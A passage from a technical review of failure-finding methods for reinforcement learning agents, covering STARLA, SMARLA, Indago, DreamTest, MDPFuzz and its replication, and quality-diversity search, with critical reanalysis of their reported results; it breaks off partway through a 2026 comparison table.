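How STARLA executes these episodes raises a further doubt. The tester puts the simulator in the episode's first state and lets the agent act. If the agent does not choose the recorded action, the tester shows it the recorded state in place of the real one. If it still chooses differently, the tester discards the episode. In the example, the real cart is further left than in the new episode, so the agent may choose left where the episode has "right". The tester then shows it the recorded state, in which the cart is closer to the edge, and the agent pushes right.

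This check can reject very little. The policy is deterministic and the recorded choices came from the same agent, so showing it the recorded state should always produce the recorded action. The run then amounts to replaying a fixed list of actions. The standard versions of both tasks are random only in their starting state, so in those versions the agent would repeat P if left alone from p1. Any new failure that crossover produces must therefore involve at least one moment when the agent was shown a state it was not in.

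Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the substitution by arguing that real sensors are noisy and that the swapped states were similar. They report a cosine distance below 0.25 for 94% of the swaps in Cart Pole and 99% in Mountain Car. But cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors, and a distance below 0.25 allows angles of up to 41 degrees. In Mountain Car, positions are much larger numbers than velocities. A car at position −1.1 moving right at 0.05 and a car at −0.4 moving left at the same speed have a cosine distance of about 0.01 on the raw values, even though one is next to the left edge and the other is near the bottom of the valley.

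Better evidence is that position, speed and angle varied little within the inspected abstract states. Still, a failure that depends on a false observation is evidence about robustness to sensor errors, and the paper itself criticises adversarial attacks for testing robustness with unrealistic states. It describes the deviations as infrequent but does not report how many failures depended on one.

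Because the abstraction rounds values, it can also merge states in which the agent acts differently, although the paper says that the agent chooses the same action throughout an abstract state. In the example, a state with values of 41.8 for left and 41.3 for right would match p3, but the agent would push left in that state. A smaller d makes such mismatches less common but also makes it harder to find places where two episodes can join.

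### Rules for when the agent fails

The team also trained single decision trees, which an engineer can read as rules, to distinguish the confirmed failures from successful random episodes. One Cart Pole rule predicts failure if an episode visits abstract states 12 and 23 but never abstract state 5. In states 12 and 23, the cart is near the right edge and the pole leans strongly to the right, so the agent pushes right to catch it and leaves the track. In state 5, the cart still has room to recover. The Cart Pole rules had a median precision of 98.75%, meaning nearly every episode they flagged was a failure, and they caught 98.9% of the failures.

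Some of this accuracy may be artificial, because the failing examples came from STARLA and the successful ones from ordinary runs. A tree could do well partly by recognising episodes that were joined together from parts of others. The rule is still useful. According to the paper, the agent has no choice but to push right in that position. However, pushing left would probably let the pole fall, which ends the episode without a violation. The agent had no reason to learn this, since its reward does not penalise leaving the track.

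### Access, and agents that rarely fail

Zolfagharian and colleagues class STARLA as data-box testing, but it needs the agent's value estimate for every action in every recorded state, which a supplier may not include in its logs. Many agents have no such estimates because their training adjusts the policy directly, and the formula does not suit continuous actions such as joint forces. STARLA also needs control over what the agent observes.

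The greater obstacle is that the classifier needs many failures. Both agents failed often in random testing, but an agent that fails once in 10,000 episodes would probably produce no failures in 1,500 random runs, leaving the classifier with only the mistakes of the agent's earlier versions. Slow simulators are also a problem. In Cart Pole, the classifier became less accurate with fewer than 670 episodes. At 18 seconds per episode, as in the CARLA tests mentioned earlier, the full Cart Pole budget of 6,941 episodes would take about 35 hours.

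### From testing to monitoring

The researchers' next project, *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian and Abdellatif, 2023), used the same abstraction and a random forest to predict a failure while the episode is still running. Zolfagharian's doctoral thesis, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (2024), gives the details. Its chapter on STARLA corrects a misprint in the crossover algorithm but repeats the experiments with the same numbers, so the questions about execution remain open.

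The monitor uses only the states visited so far, which makes it a stricter test of the abstraction. It raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the predicted failure probability reaches 50%. In 1,000 new episodes per task, it caught all 99 failures in Cart Pole, with 11 false alarms, and all 132 in Mountain Car, with 2 false alarms. On average, more than 70% of the episode remained when the alarm was raised. The agent's value estimates evidently carry early signs of failure in these tasks.

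The best setting for Mountain Car was now d = 5, a hundred times finer than in STARLA. Values of d from 0.5 to 1,000 had done about equally well on complete episodes, but they differed widely in how soon the monitor became accurate. This fits the suspicion that STARLA's classifier relied on how episodes ended.

Zolfagharian also tried the monitor on a simulated three-lane highway, where the agent had to drive fast without hitting other cars. It predicted 40 of 59 collisions and raised 46 false alarms. Recording how often the agent visited each abstract state, rather than only whether it did, made the predictions more accurate late in an episode but increased false alarms to 67. The thesis does not apply STARLA itself to the highway task.

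## Indago and DreamTest: predicting failures from training logs

Indago is a tool by Biagiola and Tonella. Unlike STARLA, it predicts failure before the agent takes a step. It trains a classifier on the passes and failures in the agent's training log, uses it to estimate how likely the agent is to fail in each new configuration, and simulates only the configurations with the highest estimates.

The experiments used three agents. In Parking, the task described earlier, a configuration consists of 24 numbers. In Humanoid, 47 numbers set the robot's joint positions and speeds, each within 0.03 of a standard posture, and the robot fails if it falls within 300 steps. In Driving, twelve commands lay out a track, and the agent steers a car using camera images and fails if the car leaves the road. Training continued until the agent had passed 100 episodes in a row. By the 3/n rule, even 100 independent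 passes would not rule out a failure rate of 3%, and these passes are weaker evidence than independent ones because training stopped as soon as the agent reached 100 in a row.

### Learning from an outdated log

Failures are rare in the log. After the researchers dropped the first 30% of episodes, each task had between 194 and 270 failures among several thousand episodes. A classifier could be right nearly every time by always predicting a pass. Indago therefore gives each example a weight of N/(2n), where N is the number of examples and n is the number in its class. With 200 failures among 6,000 episodes, each failure has a weight of 15 and each pass about 0.52, so the two classes count equally overall.

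The early log entries are also a problem, because an untrained agent acts at random and fails in almost every configuration, so its failures reveal little about the configuration. Biagiola and Tonella tried dropping different shares of the log and got the best classifier by removing the first 50% in Parking, 10% in Humanoid and 30% in Driving.

Later log entries can be wrong too, because the agent keeps learning and still tries random actions. *DreamTest* measured this by running the final agent on most of the configurations in the logs for these tasks. Its figures imply that about 60% of the recorded failures in Parking and Humanoid, and nearly 40% in Driving, became passes. In Humanoid, almost as many configurations changed from pass to failure (406) as from failure to pass (439). This suggests that chance explains the changes better than learning does, since the simulator can give different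 outcomes from the same start.

The classifiers were not very accurate. On held-out log entries, their precision was 24% in Parking, 62% in Humanoid and 25% in Driving, and they caught 17%, 48% and 12% of the recorded failures, respectively. Biagiola and Tonella favoured precision over recall because a false alarm wastes a simulator run, and they argue that a search needs only rough guidance.

### Searching for configurations

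Indago can search by hill climbing, which improves one configuration at a time:

1. Start from a random configuration, or from one in which the agent failed during training.
2. Make several slightly changed copies, allowing only changes that keep the task solvable.
3. Keep the version with the highest predicted chance of failure.
4. Repeat until the time is up, which was 5 seconds in Parking and Humanoid and 30 in Driving.
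5. Run the agent on the result.

The alternative is a genetic algorithm, which also swaps parameters between configurations. Both searches can change parameters at random or follow the gradient of the classifier's output, which shows how strongly each parameter affects the prediction. Suppose the agent can now park from a position where it once failed, and the gradient is largest and positive for the car's heading. The search then increases the heading. If the heading reaches half a turn, the car faces away from the target and has to turn round before it can park, which may make it fail.

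### What Indago found

Each method proposed 100 configurations, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. In Humanoid and Driving, they ran each configuration ten times and counted it as a failure if the agent failed in more than half of the runs. They mainly compared Indago with sampling, a 2018 method by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues that draws many random configurations and runs the one the classifier scores highest. The table shows the average number of failures. Both Indago searches started from logged failures and used the gradient.

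| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Rerunning logged failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Biagiola and Tonella report that hill climbing found 50% more failures than sampling. The rounded figures in the table give 42%, with no gain in Parking. Rerunning old failures, which requires no classifier, found more failures than hill climbing in Parking and about as many in Driving, but it provides only a few hundred tests.

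To see whether Indago depends on such failures, the researchers trained new agents in easier conditions, so that most of the logged failures no longer made the trained agents fail. Rerunning the logged failures found 1 failure in Parking, 1 in Humanoid and 2 in Driving. Hill climbing from random starts with the classifier found 3 in each task. The researchers also tried hill climbing with a regressor, a model that predicts how close the agent came to failing, such as how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. This found 3 failures in Parking, 12 in Humanoid and 10 in Driving. A regressor can learn from near misses when failures are scarce, but the tester has to choose a good measure of closeness. In Parking, the measure was episode length, and the regressor did no better than the classifier.

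The failures in the main experiment were avoidable. When the researchers continued training the agents on the failing configurations, the agents learned to pass them.

The genetic algorithm found the most failures, but many were alike. Biagiola and Tonella grouped similar configurations into clusters and measured how evenly each method's failures were spread across them, from 0% if all were in one cluster to 100% if the spread was even. In Parking, the genetic algorithm scored 2% and hill climbing 93%. They therefore recommend hill climbing. On average, its failures were 78% more diverse than sampling's in configuration and 74% more diverse in the agent's behaviour. The measure is coarse, though. In Parking, sampling's failures were all in one cluster (a spread of 0%) but covered 50% of the clusters, so there must have been only two.

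### Searching for failure and diversity together

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, made diversity part of the search. Their tool, Indago-Nexus, maximises two quantities for each configuration e:

- O₁ = s(e), the classifier's predicted chance of failure;
- O₂ = Div(e, E), the distance between e and the set E of tests already selected.

The distance is either the average distance to the earlier tests or the distance to the nearest cluster of them. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* had already combined a surrogate with a search for diverse environments.

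Usually no single configuration is best on both objectives, so the search keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both. It then adds one of these to E, either the one with the highest predicted chance of failure or the "knee point", which offers the best compromise. The process repeats with the larger set.

Indago-Nexus was compared with Indago's genetic algorithm over 50 runs, with each cluster of similar agent trajectories counted as one kind of failure. In Parking, the median Indago-Nexus run found 7 kinds of failure, compared with 5 for the genetic algorithm, but only 10 failures in total, compared with 14.5. In Driving, Indago-Nexus found 5.5 kinds and the genetic algorithm found 3, and in Humanoid both found one. The choice of baseline probably favored Indago-Nexus, since hill climbing had produced more diverse failures than the genetic algorithm in the original study.

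Bartlett and colleagues also report that Indago-Nexus took up to 67% less time than Indago to find its first failure. This percentage is doubtful because Indago's median time looks like a fixed time limit. It was 150.5 in both Parking and Humanoid, with an interquartile range of at most 0.03, and the wait for a chance event would vary far more than that.

In Parking, always choosing the candidate with the highest predicted chance of failure led to 7 failures, while choosing the knee point led to 10. This may be because a search for the highest score also finds the configurations whose chance of failure the classifier overestimates most. In Driving, however, choosing the highest prediction led to more failures than choosing the knee point.

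### Simulating the episode with a world model

Indago uses only the configuration and the outcome of each logged episode. Training also produces a record of every observation, action and reward. van den Wildenberg (2025), in *Surrogate Reloaded*, tried a recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, as the failure predictor. DreamTest goes further and learns a world model, which predicts how an episode will unfold step by step. For a new configuration, it works as follows:

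1. Convert the configuration into a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the situation.
2. Predict the agent's next action. The model has learned to imitate the agent, so it doesn't need to run the real policy.
3. Calculate the next hidden state from the current one, the action and the configuration. Part of it is random, so the same configuration can lead to different episodes.
4. Predict the observation, the reward, the probability that the episode ends here, and the probability that such an ending is a failure.
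5. Repeat until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches the time limit.

If dₜ is the predicted probability that an episode which has reached step t ends there, and yₜ is the predicted probability that this ending is a failure, the episode's score is

Σ (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₜ₋₁) dₜ yₜ.

Suppose an imagined drive has a 10% chance of ending at step 1 and, if it continues, a 50% chance of ending at step 2. Otherwise it ends at step 3. The three endings have probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If the failure predictions for those endings are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.18 = 0.605. DreamTest averages this score over several imagined episodes and uses the average only to rank configurations, because its training overrepresented failures.

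### DreamTest against Indago's classifier

*DreamTest* compares the two predictors in the same three tasks, using outcomes from the final agent. The prediction score in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores the failure rate. The last two columns give the average number of new failures in 50 simulator runs, using ten copies of each predictor and the search that worked best for that predictor. A failure counts as new if its configuration differs from that of every logged failure when rounded to four decimal places.

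| Task | Failure rate | Prediction score, Indago's classifier | Prediction score, DreamTest | New failures, Indago's classifier | New failures, DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.120 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.149 | 0.198 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| Driving | 0.128 | 0.235 | 0.422 | 6.4 | 12.2 |

DreamTest's scores are still far from 1, but it ranked failures better than Indago's classifier in every task. With the simplest search, which scores 3,000 random configurations and runs the top 50, DreamTest found 6.6 new failures in Parking against Indago's 2.7, 21.5 in Humanoid against 14.3, and 12.2 in Driving against 6.4.

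Several other results were less favourable to DreamTest. The Humanoid difference in the table may be due to chance (p = 0.10), and a simple polynomial model predicted failures there almost as well, scoring 0.177. With the genetic algorithm, DreamTest found fewer new failures than Indago's classifier in both Parking (10.1 against 11.2) and Driving (3.8 against 5.5). With hill climbing, the two tied in Driving.

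In Driving, the final agent failed in 12.8% of the logged configurations. At that rate, 50 random tests should produce about six failures, but random testing found fewer than one new failure on average. The difference is unexplained, though the logged tracks may have been harder than the ones drawn for random testing. If they were not, DreamTest's 12.2 failures would be only about twice the six expected by chance.

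An additional experiment tested whether imagining the episode helps. The researchers skipped that step and predicted failure directly from the trained world model's representation of the configuration. On the original log labels, the prediction score dropped from 0.156 to 0.121 in Parking and from 0.393 to 0.177 in Driving. It hardly changed in Humanoid, probably because the starting posture largely determines whether the robot falls.

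### When the model expects success

Imagined episodes can be too optimistic. In Driving, DreamTest's imagined car sometimes continued past the point where the real one crashed. Researchers have found the same tendency in robotics, where developers use video generated by world models to evaluate a policy without running the robot. Both models compared in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tended to make tasks easier than they were. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline models showed grasps succeeding that had failed in the simulator, and further training reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

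Optimism doesn't affect ranking if it is the same everywhere. Across 18 robot policies, the success rates that *PlayWorld* (2026) predicted had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones. But optimism can vary between configurations. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), moving a basket made a policy's success rate collapse, while the world model still predicted that it would usually succeed. A tester who relied on such a model would rank this configuration low and never run it in the simulator, so the simulator would correct the model's false alarms but not this missed failure.

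*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a partial repair. Late in an episode, with false alarms on 10% of successes, the repaired model caught 70% of failures, up from 53%. Its training data included these episodes, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

### When a surrogate saves time

Let p be the share of random tests that fail, q the share of the surrogate's proposals that fail (its precision), c the time for one simulator run and g the time needed to find one proposal. Random testing takes c/p per failure, and the surrogate takes (c + g)/q. Leaving training aside, the surrogate is faster if

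c > g / (q/p − 1).

In Humanoid, Indago's hill climbing found 3 failures per 100 tests and random testing found 1, but Indago spent 5 seconds searching for each test. Indago therefore saves time only if a simulator run takes more than 2.5 seconds. With one-second runs, random testing would find a failure every 100 seconds and Indago every 200.

Training the surrogate adds a fixed amount of time, up to 10 minutes for Indago's classifier and about 200 minutes for ten DreamTest models for Parking. The next table combines these times with the Parking results for the simplest search, where 4% of proposals from a single classifier and 13.2% of those from ten DreamTest models were new failures. The 18-second runs take as long as the CARLA tests mentioned earlier.

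| Method | Runs per failure | 20 failures, 1-second runs | 20 failures, 18-second runs | 100 failures, 18-second runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 71 | 24 minutes | 7.1 hours | 35.7 hours |
| Indago's classifier | 25 | 18 minutes | 2.7 hours | 12.7 hours |
| DreamTest | 7.6 | 3.4 hours | 4.1 hours | 7.1 hours |

With 18-second runs, DreamTest overtakes the classifier after about 36 failures. The table excludes tuning and scoring time and assumes constant precision, though in practice precision would probably fall as the tester moves down the ranking.

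Precision measured on the log can be badly misleading in this calculation. Indago's Humanoid classifier had 62% precision on logged episodes, but at most 4% of its proposals made the final agent fail. A tester would do better to run a small batch of proposals first and use the share that make the agent fail.

### Does the search only find familiar failures?

A predictor trained on past failures may steer the search towards the same kinds of failure. The clearest example is DreamTest with the genetic algorithm in Driving. Of the 36.8 failures it found per run, 33 were exact copies of logged ones, and the new ones covered an average of only 1.1 clusters of behaviour. The researchers suspect that the model was too accurate around the old failures, which kept the search near them. Ranking random configurations with the same model found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 clusters.

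Indago's hill climbing mostly produced new examples of the kinds of failure already found among rerun training failures, although Biagiola and Tonella conclude that the two sets are highly complementary. They base this conclusion on purity, the probability that two failures drawn with replacement from the same cluster come from the same method. They treat any purity above 50% as a sign of separation, but perfectly mixed clusters also score above 50% whenever one method supplies more failures than the other. In Parking, there were 31 rerun failures and 13 from hill climbing, so perfect mixing would give a purity of (31/44)² + (13/44)² = 58%. The measured value for configurations was 60%. In Driving, it was 54%, where perfect mixing would give 50%.

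The genetic algorithm's purity in Parking was much higher, at 82% against an expected 50%. But all its failures were in one cluster, while the rerun failures were spread over both clusters.

DreamTest also predicted failures best on configurations unlike most of the log, such as the 20% of tracks with the most curvature, where it scored 0.475 and the next-best model 0.329. For parking spaces that had never been the target in training, its lead was not statistically significant. When it ranked random configurations, the new failures it found covered more clusters of behaviour than those found by the other surrogates at nearly every setting from 2 to 40 clusters. Part of this advantage comes from finding more failures, since a run with seven failures can't cover more than seven clusters. In Driving, several other surrogates covered more clusters when the number of clusters was small.

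None of these measures can reveal a kind of failure that every method missed, because the researchers formed the clusters from the failures they had found. Random testing could reveal one, since it doesn't depend on the training log. But only about one in 100 random tests fails in Indago's tasks, so collecting even 50 failures for comparison would take about 5,000 configurations per task.

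## MDPFuzz: coverage-guided fuzzing and its replication

To avoid repeating similar tests, software fuzzers typically keep any input that makes the program run code no earlier input reached, then alter that input further. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) applies this idea to trained policies, counting a test as new if it takes the agent through an unfamiliar sequence of states. The tester needs no training log, only a simulator that accepts a chosen start state and reports the states visited and the total reward.

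Pang and colleagues alter only the start of an episode, because a change in the middle could create a sequence of events that would never happen. They also ignore isolated odd decisions, since these rarely matter, so the oracle records only collisions and falls. In CARLA, they forced a car's steering fully left or right in randomly chosen frames of a 10-second drive. None of 1,000 drives ended in a collision when 1% of the frames were affected, but 11.5% did when half were affected.

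### How the fuzzer works

1. Draw start states at random for two hours. These "seeds" form the pool.
2. Run the agent from each seed and from a slightly changed copy. If the change has size ‖Δ‖ and the two total rewards are r and r′, the seed's sensitivity is |r − r′| / ‖Δ‖.
3. Pick a seed with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, and alter it at random within limits that keep the task solvable.
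4. Run the agent from the altered start. If it fails, record the failure.
5. If it passes, add the start to the pool if the total reward was lower than the parent's or the sequence of states was new.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 12 hours.

To judge novelty, the fuzzer estimates how densely earlier tests have covered the states in the new sequence. Comparing each sequence with all earlier ones would be slow: with 1,000 stored sequences, it took 54 seconds per test in CARLA. Pang and colleagues instead use Gaussian mixture models, which describe the states visited so far as a weighted sum of bell curves. One model covers single states and another covers pairs of consecutive states. For a sequence of M states, the density is

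p(s₀) × Π p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ), with t running from 0 to M − 2.

Because of the Markov property, the models need to describe only single states and pairs of consecutive states. In CARLA, these contain 17 and 34 numbers, compared with 1,700 for a whole sequence. MDPFuzz treats a sequence as new if its density under the models is low. Calculating the density takes 0.25 seconds, regardless of how many tests came before.

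Suppose a Lunar Lander seed is an initial push of (300, −200), from which the agent lands with a reward of 240. Changing the push by (3, 4), a distance of 5, lowers the reward to 190, so the sensitivity is 50/5 = 10. If the sensitivities in the pool add up to 200, the fuzzer picks this seed 5% of the time. It then changes the push to (340, −230), and the agent lands with a reward of 250. Because the reward did not fall, the fuzzer does not keep the new start on the basis of reward.

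But the lander took an unusual path, with a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01. The fuzzer adds the start to the pool, estimates its sensitivity and updates the mixture models. The same path now has a density of 0.048, so a similar landing would no longer count as new. The density values are from Pang and colleagues' illustration. If the lander had crashed, the fuzzer would have recorded the failure and left the start out of the pool.

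The fuzzer uses the reward both to pick seeds and to decide which ones to keep, which is a weakness in Cart Pole, where all successful runs get the same reward. A seed whose slightly changed copy also passes has a sensitivity of zero, so the fuzzer never picks it.

### The original results

Pang and colleagues tested five agents, not all of them trained by reinforcement learning. ACAS Xu is an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In Cooperative Navigation, three agents must reach landmarks without hitting each other, and in Bipedal Walker a two-legged robot crosses ground with steps, pits and stumps. The table gives averages over three 12-hour runs.

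| Task | How the agent learned | Altered starts tested | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 | 4.7% |
| CARLA | imitating an expert | 3,167 | 88 | 2.8% |
| ACAS Xu | labelled examples | 161,543 | 136 | 0.08% |
| Cooperative Navigation | reinforcement learning | 531,200 | 81 | 0.02% |
| Bipedal Walker | reinforcement learning | 6,602 | 124 | 1.9% |

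The experiments did not include a random testing baseline. In CARLA, the first agent collided once during the initial two hours of random sampling, which suggests that fuzzing helped there. In Bipedal Walker, the 1.9% is close to the 1.8% that Kang and colleagues later measured for random testing of what appears to be the same agent.

Pang and colleagues compared MDPFuzz with a version that ignored novelty and kept only starting states that led to lower rewards. This version found far fewer failures. In ACAS Xu it found hardly any after the first four hours, while the full method found 37 more. They say the reduced version ran out of seeds, but their published algorithm never removes a seed from the pool.

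### The replication

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, first tried to reproduce the results with the original code and found serious bugs. In Cooperative Navigation, the pool stored a reference to the simulator's state instead of a copy, so each stored initial state became the final state of its episode. The fuzzer then altered episodes that were already over. In Bipedal Walker, about 20% of the alterations changed nothing.

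The published code included the comparison version without novelty only for Bipedal Walker. That version still calculated every density, although it didn't use the results. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that these unnecessary calculations also slowed it down in the original experiments.

After the bugs were fixed, the version without novelty, called Fuzzer, found more failures than MDPFuzz in every task except CARLA, one of the four. With the bugs left in, MDPFuzz found more failures in Cooperative Navigation as well as CARLA. The original paper also had MDPFuzz ahead in Cooperative Navigation, so the bugs were probably present when Pang and colleagues ran their experiments. Fuzzer did better partly because it was faster. Outside CARLA, it needed less than half of the 12 hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz.

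To separate the effect of speed from that of guidance, the replicators reimplemented both fuzzers from the published description and gave each method 5,000 tests with no time limit. They also added random testing and the tasks Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi (in which the agent collects and delivers a passenger on a grid). Fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in all seven tasks, with 175% more in ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA. In every task except CARLA, MDPFuzz spent more time calculating densities than running tests. Other settings of the mixture models did not change the overall result.

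So the guidance itself did not help, even ignoring its computing time. The CARLA result is the least certain, because MDPFuzz did better with the original code and Fuzzer did better with the new code, with only three runs of each. Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven tasks, which supports the rest of Pang and colleagues' design. Mazouni and Gotlieb recommend dropping the density model, and Kang and colleagues cite these findings as the reason for using an updated MDPFuzz in 2026.

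The original code also contained a separate copy of the fuzzer for each task, which made errors harder to find. Mazouni and Gotlieb called for a shared framework for such experiments. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that partly meets this need by attaching a tester's method to the reset and step functions that most simulators have. The replication had already used the tool for Cart Pole.

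### Why novelty may not lead to failures

This measure causes some of the trouble. Mazouni and Gotlieb saw that most densities were close to either zero or infinity. Multiplying a hundred factors produces such extremes. If each factor is 2, the product is about 10³⁰, and if each is 0.5, it is about 10⁻³⁰. The result also depends on the units. If a state consists of one position, recording it in centimetres instead of metres makes every factor 100 times smaller, so a familiar sequence could count as new. The original code capped each ratio at 1, which prevents infinite values but pushes long sequences towards zero. For example, a hundred ratios of 0.95 multiply to 0.006, which is below the threshold.

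Even a perfect measure of novelty might not help a fuzzer find failures. In ordinary software, an input can reveal a bug in a line of code only by running that line, so a fuzzer has to reach new code. A policy has no equivalent of unexecuted code, because the same network chooses the action in every state. In a continuous environment, almost every episode is new in some respect, and nearly all the new ones are harmless.

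Keeping harmless seeds can reduce the number of failures the fuzzer finds. Suppose that an altered start fails 4% of the time if its parent entered the pool for a low reward, and 1% of the time if its parent entered for novelty. If the pool holds three novel seeds for every low-reward one, and the fuzzer picks each seed equally often, the share of failing tests drops from 4% to 1.75%. Calculating novelty also takes time. If it doubles the time per test, the share of failing tests must double for the fuzzer to find as many failures in the same time.

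Failures may also occur in frequently visited states, which a search for new states would soon leave behind. On the ice, for example, a policy with the wrong arrow in the square below the start fails in one of the most visited squares.

### Keeping one test for each kind of behaviour

In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, the same group (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) uses novelty differently. They argue that a tester learns little from many similar crashes and should look for varied ones. To find them, they use quality-diversity search, which roboticists developed to find many good policies that solve a task in different ways. They keep the policy fixed and vary the start state instead.

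The tester first chooses a behaviour descriptor, usually two numbers that summarise how an episode went. For Lunar Lander, these are the horizontal position and vertical speed when the lander first touches the ground. For Taxi, they are the number of actions before the pick-up and the number between the pick-up and the drop-off. The descriptor is calculated from the recorded episode, so the tester has to run the agent from a starting state to find out how it behaves there.

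The main algorithm is MAP-Elites. *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search* (2024) describes it as dividing the space of behaviours into cells and keeping the best solution found in each. The algorithm repeatedly takes a solution from this archive, alters it and runs the result. The new solution enters the archive if its cell is empty or it beats the solution already there. For testing, Mazouni and colleagues reverse the usual goal, so the "best" start is the one with the lowest total reward.

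A small archive for Lunar Lander could have six cells: left, centre or right, each with a slow or fast touchdown. Six tests might go as follows:

| Test | First contact | Reward | Verdict | Effect on the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | centre, slow | 250 | pass | fills an empty cell |
| 2 | centre, slow | 210 | pass | replaces test 1 |
| 3 | left, fast | −120 | failure | fills an empty cell |
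| 4 | left, fast | −90 | failure | none, because test 3 scored lower |
| 5 | right, slow | −30 | failure | fills an empty cell |
| 6 | right, slow | −45 | pass | replaces test 5 |

The archive now holds tests 2, 3 and 6. Test 4 nearly repeated test 3, so losing it matters little, but losing test 5, a crash, is more serious. In test 6, the lander touched down, took off again and burned fuel until time ran out, which earned less than the crash but did not count as a failure. Mazouni and colleagues suggest filtering the archive for failures at the end, but it would be safer to log every failure as it occurs.

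They ran 5,000 tests per method and repeated this ten times, with an archive of 50 by 50 cells. They also tried Novelty Search, which ignores reward and favours behaviours far from earlier ones. The table shows how many more or fewer distinct failures each method found than random testing. The Lunar Lander gains for the first two methods are the highest reported.

| Method | Bipedal Walker | Lunar Lander | Taxi |
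|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | +30% | +206% | +12% |
| Novelty Search | +56% | +152% | −23% |
| MDPFuzz | +17% | about equal | −27% |

The Taxi result for MDPFuzz conflicts with the replication, where MDPFuzz beat random testing. Repeated failures may explain the difference, since Taxi has a limited number of starts and this study counted only distinct failures. On Lunar Lander, Fuzzer and MDPFuzz did no better than random testing in the replication, although the failures were clustered. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspected that small alterations explore the space poorly. But MAP-Elites also makes small alterations and found up to three times as many failures as random testing, so the choice of which starts to alter probably matters more than the size of the alterations.

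The evidence for greater diversity is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The quality-diversity methods filled clearly more cells with failures than random testing only in Lunar Lander. MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells there, but it also found 206% more failures, so most of the extra variety may come from finding more failures. The final states of MAP-Elites' failures were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues think the lander first touched down in many different places but then slid into the same edge of the terrain.

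### The cost of choosing descriptors by hand

A descriptor determines which differences the search can detect. The Lunar Lander descriptor records nothing after the first contact, so a lander that tips over and one that slides into a slope share a cell if they touched down in the same way. Adding a third number to the descriptor would separate more cases, but with 50 divisions per number there would be 125,000 cells, and 5,000 tests could fill at most 4% of them.

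Someone who knows the task has to choose the descriptors again for each new environment. Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs in Bipedal Walker, all taken from earlier work on the same robot. Depending on the pair, MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more failures than random testing, while Novelty Search found anywhere from about 20% fewer to 90% more. MAP-Elites is therefore safer when the tester is unsure of the descriptors, because the reward still guides its search if they are poor.

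Tests that produce varied behaviour also do not necessarily start from varied initial states. Lin and colleagues report that quality-diversity search found many failures in their experiments, although its test cases were not very diverse.

The 2024 experiments fixed all random draws, so each start led to one behaviour and one verdict. In a random environment, the same start could belong to several cells and fail only sometimes. In *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues use such random runs to define a general behaviour space that requires no knowledge of the task. They report more diverse failures without a significant drop in the number of failures, whereas in 2024 the group reported gains in both diversity and number.

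## Five fuzzing methods against random testing: the 2026 comparison

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the people who developed them, and each group chose its own agents, time limits and baselines. Kang and colleagues gave five fuzzing methods the same agents and the same 12 hours per run, and added random testing as a sixth. They ran each method five times on each of three tasks:

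| Task | Agent's failure rate in 1,000 random tests | What the tests vary | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 1.1% | the car's starting position | not reaching the top within 200 steps |
| Bipedal Walker | 1.6% | 15 numbers that describe the terrain | falling within 300 steps |
| CARLA | 7.2% | 63 numbers for such things as the route, the weather and the other vehicles | a collision, or not arriving within 200 steps |

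A failure counted only if a second, independently trained policy passed the same test.

Two of the five methods are MDPFuzz and quality-diversity search, which Kang and colleagues call QDFuzz. They used the version of MDPFuzz updated after Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication, so its results probably aren't evidence for the original density model. The other three methods are new in this comparison.

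*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CureFuzz, which measures novelty with two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output. A large error marks a state that earlier tests seldom visited. When choosing which starting states to alter, CureFuzz gives priority to those that combine novelty with a low reward and a strong response to small changes.

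Li, Wu and colleagues proposed G-Model in *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies* (2023). It generates tests with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The researchers steer the model towards tests that end in an unfamiliar state.

SeqDivFuzz compares each episode with earlier ones while the episode is still running, using a network that estimates how similar two sequences are. If the episode appears too similar to earlier ones, SeqDivFuzz stops it and uses the time for another test.

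### Failures found in 12 hours

Kang and colleagues count two failures as different if either the start or the trajectory differs. The table gives the average number of these "unique" failures per run.

| Method | Mountain Car | Bipedal Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
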